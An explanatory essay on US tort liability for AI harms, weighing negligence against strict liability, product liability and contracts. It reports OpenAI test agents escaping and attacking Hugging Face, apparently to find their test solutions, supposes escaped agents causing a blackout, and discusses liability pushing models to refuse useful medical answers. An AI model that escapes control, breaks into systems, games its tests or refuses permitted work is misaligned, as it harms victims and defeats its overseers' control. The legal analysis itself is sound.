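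The strict courts produce too much care because extra precautions make an accident less likely and also make the developer less likely to have to pay if one happens. Moving from thorough to extreme precautions reduces the developer's expected damages by $360 million. Only $50 million of that reduction comes from preventing harm. The other $310 million is expected harm that the victims would bear instead of the developer, because they would now lose their case.

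Calfee and Craswell showed that a company may take too much or too little care even if courts are as likely to set the standard too high as too low. But uncertainty doesn't always lead to the wrong level of care. If courts found basic precautions inadequate 80% of the time and thorough ones 20% of the time, basic precautions would cost the developer $1.3 billion and thorough ones $1.08 billion, so it would choose thorough ones.

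Courts could discourage excessive care by making a careless company pay only for the harm that due care would have prevented. Calfee and Craswell found that companies never take too much care under this rule. In the strict-court example, thorough precautions would cost the developer about $1.05 billion and become its cheapest choice, assuming that the 10% of courts that accept them treat them as due care. But when courts are lenient, the rule makes companies even more tempted to take too little care. The rule is also hard to apply, because after a blackout nobody could tell whether extreme precautions would have prevented it. In such cases, courts sometimes make the careless company pay for all the harm.

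Uncertainty can also stop useful projects. *Litigation and Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) models courts that sometimes wrongly decide that a safe design needed more precautions. In the model, these errors cause some companies with safe designs to give up projects that would have benefited society.

Large companies may therefore prefer a clear rule to a lenient one. In *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov say that sophisticated corporations, unsurprisingly, accept less favorable rules if they are clear. This may be partly why some AI developers ask for legislation. Clearer law might also make companies more careful. *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that companies tend to comply more when the law is less uncertain, but that the market for legal advice tends to reduce their compliance over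 time.

### Can case law keep up?

A jury learns of a risk only after it has caused harm. A 0.4% chance of a blackout may look much larger to people who have just lived through one, and this hindsight would push courts toward the strict end of the table. Hand could check his judgment against the decisions of captains who had taken shelter before the storm. People harmed by an AI model might find similar evidence if a rival developer had delayed its own model after seeing the same behavior in tests.

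Judges also decided both of Hand's barge cases, whereas ordinary jurors would decide many cases against AI developers. Weil replies that juries routinely rely on experts from both sides. He adds that a jury would know more about the system than a regulator could have known before its release, because the system would have failed in a particular way before the trial. That is true of the system's weaknesses, but the jury also has to judge how the risk looked before the failure. Fathom, an advocacy group, thinks reasonable care could be an excellent way to govern AI but warns that it might hamper innovation without making society much safer.

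Most lawsuits settle without a ruling, and a settlement sets no precedent. A developer can afford to pay one victim generously if it fears a ruling that thousands of others could use, so it has the most reason to settle the cases it is most likely to lose. Courts may therefore hear mainly weaker claims and say little about what careful development involves.

Cases that reach a ruling take years. Hand's decision about the radios came more than four years after the barges sank, and his decision about the Anna C came three years after it sank. Neither case involved difficult technology. Ball reports that AI developers already update their models almost every week. At that pace, a developer would update a model more than 200 times between the storm and Hand's ruling on the radios, and would probably have replaced it long before then.

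The delay matters less if the ruling is about how a company behaves. A ruling that developers must monitor their agents during tests could apply to the next ten models as well as to the one that caused the harm. But the court in *Carroll Towing* deliberately ruled narrowly, and a court facing unfamiliar technology might be just as cautious. A later developer could then argue that its model or tests were different.

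Weil accepts that judges may be too slow and wants legislatures to set the liability rules in advance. This works well for strict liability, which a statute can impose without defining how much care is enough. It would do less for negligence, because if a statute required only reasonable care, developers would still have to wait for courts to decide what that meant.

Defenders of the common law reply that it has coped with new technologies before. The Justice Speakers Institute argues that courts can handle AI without a new legal framework by applying the ordinary test of how a reasonable person would have acted in similar circumstances. Courts can sometimes adapt quickly. Hurwitz and Lu recount that American judges were accepting X-rays as evidence by 1897, two years after Wilhelm Röntgen demonstrated their medical use. Surgeons were soon advised to use X-rays in difficult cases, partly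 to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Safety standards for railroads and cars took much longer to develop. In the mid-nineteenth century, courts judged railroad accidents without any formal safety codes. A trade association later developed standards for brakes and couplings, and Congress eventually wrote standards into law. Car makers argued for years that features such as seat belts were impractical, and Congress passed the main federal law on vehicle safety only in 1966. Until then, courts in both industries learned what was dangerous from accidents. This history supports using courts until somebody can write a standard more than it supports using them instead of one. Courts may also get less practice with AI, because a developer's first serious accident could cause $100 billion in harm.

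## Could the victims of an AI catastrophe win in court?

Suppose hackers use a frontier model to break into the control systems of several power companies, and five states lose electricity for a week. A man who depends on a ventilator at home dies when its batteries run out. A bakery throws away $2,000 of spoiled butter and cream and loses $30,000 in sales. The hackers live abroad and will never pay anybody, so the man's family and the baker sue the company that developed the model.

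RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024) finds that developers already face considerable liability, especially if they skip rigorous safety procedures, but nobody can be sure how courts will apply existing law to AI. Tort law also varies by state, so victims might win in one state and lose in another on the same facts. The legal blog barnoldlaw reprints the RAND report's key findings in *AI Liability* (2024).

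### Does the developer owe strangers anything?

The family never bought anything from the developer, but this doesn't defeat their claim, because a developer owes reasonable care to strangers too. Lawfare notes that a contract can sometimes limit this duty.

A judge could still rule that the developer had no duty in this kind of case, which would end the lawsuit before a jury considered how careful the developer had been. Courts have sometimes done this to protect ordinary commerce. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* cites rulings that car dealers don't have to find out whether their customers have valid driver's licenses, even though some customers will predictably drive badly. A developer could argue that selling access to a general-purpose model is just as ordinary. The family could reply that the developer had tested its model's hacking ability and knew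 what a criminal could do with it.

Much depends on whether the developer could have foreseen the harm. Courts may ask this three times, when deciding whether the developer had a duty, whether it breached that duty, and whether the breach was closely enough connected to the harm, a test lawyers call proximate cause. Abungu (2026) argues that courts should decide duty by clear rules that favor victims, and leave the detailed examination of facts for breach and proximate cause. This would make it harder for a developer to get the victims' case dismissed before handing over its internal records.

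RAND thought the evidence on foreseeability was mixed. Developers openly discuss the danger of misuse and take precautions against it, which suggests that they foresee it. But many of the dangers were new and had never led to harm. The argument that they were too new to foresee became weaker in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. California later sued OpenAI over the attack and noted that the company had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A company with that record would struggle to convince a jury that it did not foresee a cyberattack.

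### What if a criminal gave the orders?

The developer will say that the hackers caused the blackout. Lawyers call a later wrongdoer like this an intervening cause, which sometimes relieves an earlier, careless party of liability. According to RAND, most American courts now hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling somebody else's wrongdoing if that wrongdoing was reasonably foreseeable. But some courts require it to have been especially easy to foresee, and others may refuse to impose liability even then. RAND expected states to disagree about liability for AI, as they have about liability for guns.

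The same question arises in a Florida case, where a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anybody. A developer could use the same defense against the family. The defense would be stronger if the hackers asked only ordinary coding questions, which may not have revealed their purpose, than if they asked for ways into a named power company's control system, which would have made it obvious.

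Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a crypto wallet. He finds it highly implausible that the developer should have to pay just because its model made the theft possible. But he also rejects the view that developers should never pay for misuse, which he attributes to some people in the industry and calls "doctrinally and normatively indefensible".

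The family's case would be harder still if the hackers had used an open model, which anyone can download and change. Experts on a Congressional Internet Caucus panel said in October 2026 that liability may be difficult to establish when several parties have modified an open-source model (Keith, *Panel*, 2026). The original developer could say that somebody else removed the model's safeguards, and that person may be anonymous.

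Suppose instead that no hackers were involved, and the developer's own agents escaped from a test and attacked the power companies. The developer couldn't blame a criminal, but it might say that nobody chose or expected what the agents did. *Acting with AI* (2026) suggests that courts look at how the person and the agent worked together. If the person used the agent purely as a tool, ordinary law on defective products and warnings would apply. If the person and the agent planned the task together, courts would apply the test for how much control a client had over an independent contractor. The paper treats cases where an agent drifts into harm on its own as a separate category.

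Since 1 January 2026, California has barred people who develop, modify or use AI from defending themselves by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). But this doesn't make them strictly liable. A family suing for negligence would still have to prove that the developer was careless.

### Proving what caused the blackout

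The family must also show that the developer's carelessness probably caused the death. They need evidence that the hackers used this developer's model, that the attack would have failed without it, and that the precaution the family says was missing would have stopped the attack. But the hackers might have used three companies' models, or might have been able to do the same thing with a free one.

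Suppose the developer should have monitored for illicit requests, and experts agree that monitoring would have had a 40% chance of stopping the hackers. Under the usual rule the family loses, because the blackout would probably have happened anyway. If the chance had been 60%, the developer would have to pay in full. This rule can discourage worthwhile precautions. If a model carries a 0.4% risk of a $100 billion accident, monitoring that is 40% effective prevents $160 million of expected harm. Even if the monitoring cost only $10 million, a developer that skipped it could escape liability by showing that it would probably have failed.

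Courts sometimes help victims who can't tell which of several careless people hurt them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a third man, and a shot hit him in the eye. The California Supreme Court made each hunter prove that the shot wasn't his. The family could try the same argument if two developers had carelessly helped the hackers and nobody could tell whose model had found the way in. The argument would be weaker if one developer had taken due care.

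If agents had escaped from a test, causation would probably be easier to prove. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered a record of about 17,600 actions after the July breach. They also identified two flaws in Hugging Face's own software. After a blackout, the developer would point to flaws in the power companies' systems too, and in many states a jury could reduce the developer's share of the damages because of them.

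### The baker's lost sales

The family is suing over a death, which negligence law plainly covers. The baker has a harder case. The spoiled butter and cream may count as property damage, but the $30,000 in lost sales is a purely financial loss, which courts usually refuse to compensate in negligence cases. One reason is that a single careless act can cost a huge number of people money, as when a blackout closes almost every shop in five states.

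Ramakrishnan shows how this rule could leave victims of AI with no remedy. If a developer's carelessness causes its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, existing negligence law may give the customer nothing, because he has lost only money. He could sue a human salesman for fraud, but he can't sue a model. Ramakrishnan calls this the "remedial black-hole problem".

He proposes that developers should have a duty to take care not to release agents that do what the law forbids people to do. Breaking into a power company's computers is a crime, so this duty might help the baker if agents had caused the blackout. But the power companies would have the stronger claim, because the agents broke into their computers and not the bakery's.

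### Is a model a product?

The family could also sue under product liability, arguing that the model was defective. They might then not have to prove that the developer was careless. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. In the United States, Ramakrishnan writes, no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service, and services fall under ordinary negligence law.

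The most important American ruling so far came in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the death of her child. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida denied nearly all of the defendants' requests to dismiss the case. The Center for Humane Technology, which supported Garcia, reports that her claims could go forward against the company, its two founders and Google. Ramakrishnan describes the court as the first to decide whether an AI model can be a product, and it favored treating one as a product.

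But a judge who refuses to dismiss a case decides only that the plaintiff would have a valid claim if her allegations were true. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four related ones, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective or had caused the death. The ruling also doesn't bind state courts, which have the final say on their own tort law.

OpenAI faces many similar suits. The first of the better-known ones, *Raine v. OpenAI*, dates from August 2025, and plaintiffs filed seven more on a single day that November. In October 2026, the legal advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced another three, one over the death of a 15-year-old. By then, at least eight states were also suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The states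 allege that ChatGPT hurts children and gives adults dangerous medical advice, among other things.

The family could borrow an argument from another suit against OpenAI. Bowen Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT gave her a 25-day plan for coming off her epilepsy medication, and that she died as a result. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that their lawyers rely on OpenAI's published rules for its models. Users can't override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance against regulated medical advice is weaker. The lawyers argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the protection Wan needed. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model it has since discontinued. The family's lawyers could make much the same argument if a developer had protected song lyrics more firmly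 than power stations.

Even if courts agree that models are products, product liability doesn't cover many harms that happen without a commercial sale, as Ramakrishnan points out. These include harms a model causes inside the company or after somebody steals it. If the blackout began when a model escaped from a test, the family would probably have to rely on negligence.

### Who did the hacking?

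The power companies could also sue under American computer crime statutes, which let some victims bring claims. But they would have to show that the defendant accessed their computers, and with an AI agent it isn't obvious who did. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered this question on 4 August 2026 in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026).

Perplexity makes a web browser with an AI agent that can shop for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out of the Amazon store, and sued when the browser came out. A lower court ordered Perplexity to stop, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the order. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the agent sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which sent back instructions, but only the user's own browser communicated with Amazon. The court therefore concluded that the user,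 not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. It called the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes", according to Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026).

The ruling is narrow. As ZwillGen notes, the court left open the possibility that a developer could be the one accessing a computer through its agent, and it was reviewing a temporary order, not the outcome of a trial. Amazon can still pursue contract and tort claims. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported in August that Amazon had asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case.

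Still, the reasoning would make it harder for the power companies to use these statutes against the developer if hackers had directed the model from their own computers. If the developer's agents had instead escaped from a test, there would be no user to blame. If an agent is only a tool, the obvious party to hold responsible would be the developer, which was running it. The developer would then argue that it never meant to enter anyone's computers, which could be a good defense because these statutes generally require intent or knowledge.

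### Nobody hurt by the breach had to sue

The attack on Hugging Face shows how these rules might work in practice. The agents had escaped from a test of how well they could exploit software flaws, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face's investigators think the agents were looking for the solutions to their test. IBTimes UK reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently related to such tests.

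Hugging Face has the most obvious claim. It could argue that OpenAI was negligent in how it isolated and monitored its agents, but much of its loss was probably the cost of investigating and repairing the damage, which a court might treat as purely financial. Computer crime statutes can cover such costs, but Hugging Face would have to meet their requirement of intent or knowledge. Product liability would help little, because OpenAI was testing the agents, not selling them. The owners of the five datasets could also try to sue, but they may have no losses that a court could measure in money.

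Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he had no plans to sue. He may have had good commercial reasons, since his company hosts AI models and works with many of the people who make them. But if the main victim doesn't sue, OpenAI doesn't have to pay for the harm, and no court decides whether its precautions were good enough. Other developers then don't learn how much care the law requires when they test their own agents.

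A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) did sue OpenAI, in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers, or caused someone to access them, without permission. LASST relies on California's ban on the autonomy defense to answer the claim that the agents acted by themselves. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

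LASST doesn't own the computers that the agents entered, so it has to explain how the breach harmed it. The group says it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. It wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and make the company change how it develops AI.

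California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has a stronger position, because a state can sue on behalf of the public. In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, he accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to a whole community, and of breaking the state's law against unfair business practices. He alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not 80 successful attacks. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

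IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But the court might count many more violations, and Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

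The court orders that LASST and Bonta want could matter more than the money. But a judge who ordered OpenAI to test its models safely would have to specify what safe testing requires. AI safety standards are hard to write for much the same reason, and the judge would have less time and fewer engineers than a regulator.

### Contracts can move the bill

Businesses usually get access to a frontier model through a contract, which may determine who pays when something goes wrong. Software companies commonly limit what they owe a customer to about a year's fees. If a hospital pays $200,000 a year for an agent that runs its emergency systems, and the agent causes the hospital $3 million of damage, the hospital might have to bear $2.8 million of it.

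The contract may also require the hospital to reimburse the developer if an injured patient sues. The patient, who never signed the contract, can still sue the developer, but the hospital ends up paying. This arrangement makes sense if the hospital controls the danger. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that carelessly retrains a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. He doubts that any court would make the developer pay for a wrong diagnosis unless the developer had reason to expect the university to be careless.

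Holding the hospital liable makes much less sense if the fault is in the original model. The hospital can't inspect the model's training or repair it, so making the hospital pay does little to prevent the next accident. A large hospital chain might give the developer some reason to fix the problem by demanding better terms or taking its business elsewhere, but a small clinic would probably have to accept the contract it was offered or do without the agent.

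Companies can use contracts against individuals too. In January 2026, Ashley St. Clair sued Elon Musk's company xAI in New York, alleging that its chatbot Grok let people create and post nude images of her. Her claims include defective design and negligence (MLex, *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes*, 2026). xAI then sued her in Texas, alleging that she broke its terms of service by suing in New York (Law360, *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair*, 2026). St. Clair's side called the Texas suit "jurisdictional bullying".

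In July, a federal judge in New York refused to pause the transfer to Texas of a woman's lawsuit over Grok's sexual images, as Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reports. Six months after she sued, the two sides were still arguing about which court should hear the case, and the ruling did not address whether Grok was defective.

People in another case over Grok's images say they never agreed to the company's current terms. One of them opened his account in March 2009, when the terms did not bind users to future changes, according to KQED. Courts have ruled inconsistently on such disputes. After the blackout, a developer might find that thousands of victims had accounts with it and try to hold them to its terms. A court could well decide that the terms did not apply to a power failure, but the victims would have to pay lawyers to argue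 about it.

### Losses too small to sue over

Suppose the blackout also spoils $40 of food in each of 10 million homes. The total loss is $400 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer to recover $40. A class action lets one person sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim, but it would be harder to organize across five states with different tort laws, and a developer's terms of service may forbid its users from joining. A state attorney general could step in, as Bonta did, but would have to choose this case over others.

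Even under strict liability, a developer takes less care when victims don't recover all their losses. The developer in the earlier example chose thorough precautions because it expected to pay for the whole of a $100 billion accident. If it expected to pay only $40 billion, because the rest consisted of lost sales, small claims and losses that contracts had shifted to customers, its total expected cost would be $1.16 billion with thorough precautions, $900 million with basic ones and $800 million with none, so it would take none. It would take basic precautions only if it expected to pay more than $50 billion, and thorough ones only if it expected to pay more than about $83 billion.

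## Should AI developers pay even when they were careful?

Under negligence law, a developer that took due care owes nothing to the people its model hurt. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at Touro University, wants strict liability, which would make the developer pay them anyway.

### Weil's argument

Weil starts from the fact that strangers bear much of the risk of a frontier model. The price of using a model reflects its value to the buyer but not the danger to anyone else. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he imagines a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion, an expected gain of $50 billion, and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. If a life is worth $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of $80 billion, so the company would take a gamble that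 the world should refuse.

Weil's second premise in *Your AI Breaks It?* is that known precautions don't remove the risk. He quotes a 2024 letter from Anthropic to California lawmakers, which called AI safety a "nascent field where best practices are the subject of original scientific research". Anthropic was opposing rules that would prescribe particular safety techniques. It accepted that a company should be liable for a catastrophe, but only if the company's safety plan fell short of best practices and this contributed to the harm. Weil replies that if best practices are still a research topic, a company could follow all of them and still release a model that helps someone shut down a city's power grid. The right precaution might be to hold the model back until better tools exist.

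The third premise is that courts can't judge precautions nobody has found yet. Weil expects them to check whether a developer ran the usual tests, but not whether it should have built that kind of model at all.

Weil concludes that strict liability would reward developers for searching for better precautions, including ones no court would have known to demand. He told AXRP that even the leading laboratories didn't really know how to build safe systems, but that they were more likely than Congress to find out.

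Ramakrishnan disputes the third premise. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also quotes the English judge Lord Reid, who said in 1951 that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all. He argues that courts don't second-guess a motorist who takes the scenic route because society accepts that kind of risk, but it hasn't accepted the release of models that might do something terrible for reasons nobody understands. A developer that told a jury it had no way to prevent the harm would risk punitive damages, and Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had tried this defense.

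He is probably right that a court could find a release careless in itself. But the Pennsylvania test is hard to meet, and a court applying it would rarely find it careless to release a model that helps millions of people. Weil's argument still applies to a model that seems worth releasing but carries a risk that more research could have reduced.

Weil also thinks strict liability would spare victims from proving that a precaution the developer skipped, such as a round of tests, would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain decided not to search for a sailor who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the court still awarded full damages. Relaxing the requirement helps only victims who can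 prove carelessness.

### "Strict" product liability is often close to negligence

Much of product liability law would not give Weil what he wants, although lawyers often call it strict. It is strict for manufacturing defects, where one item comes out wrong. If one detonator in a million fires too early, its maker pays even if its quality control was excellent. Weil told AXRP that the AI equivalent would be shipping a copy of a model with the wrong weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), which hardly anybody worries about.

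A dangerous model would more likely have a design defect, a flaw shared by every copy. In many states, victims must then show that a reasonable alternative design, a safer model that the developer could reasonably have built, would have prevented the injury. They don't have to show that the developer was careless, but if nobody knows how to build a safer model, they lose, much as they would in a negligence case.

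Some courts ask instead whether the product was as safe as consumers expect. This test is stricter for developers, because victims don't need to describe a better design. Ramakrishnan is open to a similar test when a model does something outrageous, such as encouraging a user's psychotic delusions. Under the European Union's product liability directive, a product is also defective if it lacks the safety people have a right to expect. But a maker is generally not liable if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, which could help a developer whose model failed in a way nobody knew how to detect.

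### Is a frontier model like dynamite?

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, considers a different route to strict liability, the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities. Under this doctrine, a blasting contractor has to pay for harm however careful its crew was, but only for the kind of harm that makes blasting dangerous. If its truck knocks down a cyclist on the way to the site, the cyclist has to prove negligence. Likewise, a strictly liable AI developer might have to pay for a blackout its system caused, but not for a chatbot's bad recipe unless the developer was negligent.

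A judge, not a jury, decides whether an activity qualifies as abnormally dangerous. Many judges consult the Restatements, summaries of American law that the American Law Institute publishes. The 1977 version lists six factors to weigh, and no single one is decisive.

| Factor | Blasting near houses | Releasing a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Yes | Disputed, because nobody has a reliable probability |
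| Harm likely to be great | Yes | Yes for an attack on a power grid, no for most uses |
| Reasonable care can't remove the risk | Yes | Yes, if best practices are still a research topic |
| Activity is uncommon | Yes | Few companies train these models, but millions of people use them |
| Unsuitable place | Yes | Hard to apply, because people can use a model from anywhere |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Often not, since towns need roads | Disputed, because the benefits are also large |

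The 2010 version has only two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. A common activity therefore can't qualify, however dangerous it is.

The commentary to the 2010 version treats electricity transmission as common even if one company owns all the wires, because the wires reach most people's homes. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, but a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users looks much more like the electricity network than like blasting.

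The doctrine fits developers' internal work better. Few companies test hacking agents, and the public has no part in the tests. If agents escaped during a test and caused a blackout, the developer would resemble a contractor whose blasting had gone wrong. The attack on Hugging Face probably wouldn't qualify under the 2010 version, though, because it caused no apparent physical harm.

Even dangerous tests may not stay uncommon. Ramakrishnan expects more companies, including foreign ones, to develop models with dangerous abilities. He cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said in April 2026 that open Chinese models would match the company's newest hacking abilities within a year and a half. The doctrine could then stop applying just as the danger spreads. Shavell argued in 2018 that restricting strict liability to uncommon activities was a mistake. AI shows why, since a blackout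 does its victims the same harm however many companies could have caused it.

Another obstacle is that courts usually apply the doctrine to people who do something dangerous, not to those who sell them the means. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a case against a gun maker, Oregon's Supreme Court said that the danger must come from the activity itself, not from somebody's misuse of it. A developer that sells access to hackers is in the gun maker's position, while one that runs its own agents is in the position of a blasting contractor, because it carries out the activity itself.

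Courts have little precedent for treating software development as abnormally dangerous. Weil told AXRP in 2024 that judges were unlikely to do so unless someone first persuaded them of the risks. He thought they had the power, since they would only be applying an old doctrine to something new. Legislatures could avoid the problem by imposing strict liability themselves.

A legislature would still have to decide which models to cover. Ramakrishnan compares a model that can attack a power grid by itself with one that finds flaws in complicated code and one that finds flaws in simple code. The danger differs by degree, so he thinks drawing any line between them would require weighing risks and benefits, as a court does in a negligence case. But a legislature could decide that a model was dangerous without knowing how to make it safe, so its job would be easier than writing a safety standard.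 It would have to keep redrawing the line as models improved.

### Would developers withhold useful models?

Because developers don't collect all the benefits of their models, strict liability could make them withhold useful answers as well as whole models. Ramakrishnan gives the example of questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's answers are worth $20 million a year to its users, who pay the developer $1 million for them. Some users harm themselves with the information, at a cost of $10 million. Society gains $10 million, but a strictly liable developer loses $9 million, so it makes its model refuse. Under negligence, the developer could let the model keep answering if courts thought that was reasonable.

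Weil proposes subsidizing the benefits through grants, tax credits or prizes, and Shavell agrees that strict liability plus subsidies is the right approach in principle. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't work. If the government gave the developer $15 million a year, the developer could take the money and still refuse to answer medical questions. The government would have to pay it specifically for answering them, and then do the same for thousands of other uses. He doubts that any legislature would create such a scheme.

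Weil can avoid much of this problem by limiting strict liability to abnormally dangerous abilities, which wouldn't include medical advice. The problem remains for abilities that are very dangerous and very useful. A model that finds flaws in power station software can help the engineers who fix those flaws as well as the hackers who exploit them. A strictly liable developer might refuse to help either group.

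The best evidence that liability can hold back useful work comes from medical implants. In the late 1980s, artificial jaw joints began to fail. Vitek, the leading manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1990, and many patients sued DuPont, a far richer company that had supplied Vitek with a polymer. Companies that supplied silicone for breast implants faced similar lawsuits. In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) studied what happened to other implants, such as heart valves and hip joints.

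In American patent applications from 1985 to 1995, patenting of these implants fell by 36% after 1990 relative to other medical devices. Different trends before 1990 did not explain the fall. Implant patenting by American companies also fell relative to that of foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials from suppliers abroad. Patients' fear of implants probably doesn't explain this difference, since it should have affected foreign companies too.

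Implants were a small part of the suppliers' business, so many stopped selling to implant makers to avoid lawsuits. Galasso and Luo found no significant fall in the suppliers' own polymer patents. In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers that had no part in designing or making an implant, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimated the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the benefit of fewer faulty implants.

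Galasso and Luo think something similar could happen in AI. Suppose a small company builds a medical product on a frontier developer's model, the product injures patients, and the company goes bankrupt. The patients would sue the developer, which might then stop supplying medical companies. Hospitals would lose useful products even if the developer's research continued. But a developer can't abandon its main business as easily as DuPont could stop selling to implant makers.

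Other studies suggest that liability can encourage innovation. According to Galasso and Luo, Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that large American companies that spent more on liability insurance in the 1980s also tended to do more research. This doesn't prove that liability caused the research, because innovative companies may make riskier products. Galasso and Luo's own 2017 study is more persuasive. It found that when states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice lawsuits, patenting of medical devices fell, perhaps because doctors had less reason to want devices that prevented injuries.

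Lawsuits may also affect what companies sell more than what they invent. Galasso and Luo, in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed leading medical device companies and found that after lawsuits over one category of device, both the defendants and their competitors introduced fewer new products in that category. The decline didn't spread to other categories, and patenting didn't slow. This is what liability is supposed to achieve if the missing products were the dangerous ones, but a count of new products can't show whether they were dangerous.

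None of these studies compares strict liability with negligence. They suggest that liability can encourage safety research in some settings and drive companies out of useful markets in others. Medical implants are an example of the second effect, which is a particular concern where a rich supplier may have to pay for a small customer's mistakes.

### Misuse and open models

Under Weil's narrower rule, a developer wouldn't have to pay just because its model had taught a thief to code, since teaching people to code isn't abnormally dangerous.

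Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about strict liability for models that could help someone attack a power grid. Weil contrasts these models with guns, whose makers have had broad federal protection from lawsuits over crimes since 2005. He argues that nobody can make a gun that works for self-defense but not for murder, whereas AI developers can build safeguards against misuse. Strict liability would give them a reason to keep improving those safeguards even after matching the rest of the industry. Ramakrishnan worries that because people can use foundation models for almost anything, developers can't foresee or insure against all the possible misuses. California's Supreme Court had a similar worry in 2012, when it refused to make manufacturers pay for harm from other companies' products used alongside their own.

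If one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells it, Weil would apply strict liability only to those whose own part was abnormally dangerous. This would protect most small companies that build ordinary products on other people's models. But in many states, victims can collect all their damages from any liable company, which then has to recover the others' shares from them. The richest company could end up paying for the rest, as DuPont's experience suggests.

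Open models are harder to fit into Weil's scheme. Their publisher can't monitor how people use them or take them back. Weil argues that liability would discourage a release only when the expected harm began to rival the benefits. That assumes the publisher can charge for the benefits, but a company that gives its model away passes most of them to other people. Ramakrishnan notes that open models let independent researchers study how AI works and may stop a few companies from gaining too much power. Strict liability could prevent the open release of a powerful model even when its total benefits exceeded its harms.

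Strict liability could also encourage riskier releases. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep records that would help victims trace an attack. If a hacker runs an open model on their own computer, the developer has no such records, so victims may never be able to prove which model the hacker used. Ramakrishnan points out that a strictly liable developer might therefore prefer to release its model openly, even though this is riskier. Developers would have a similar incentive under negligence, but a court could count the decision to publish the model as carelessness.

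### What would negligence leave out?

Negligence already covers a developer that ignores warnings or skips obvious tests. Ramakrishnan suggests that when a model does something plainly wrong, such as stealing, courts could make the developer prove that it was careful. Many victims would then win without strict liability.

Negligence cases can also reveal how a company behaved, because victims have to investigate what it did. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family of a teenager who killed himself alleges that the company squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. Under strict liability, lawyers would have less need to look for such evidence, but Ramakrishnan expects them to look anyway, because proof of recklessness can bring punitive damages.

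Even if developers had to prove they had been careful, a negligence rule would not compensate the victims of a developer that took proper care. Suppose a developer took thorough precautions that every expert considered reasonable, and its agents still caused the $100 billion blackout. Under Weil's rule, the developer would owe the victims compensation, possibly far more money than it had.

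## Does liability deter a company that could never pay the damages?

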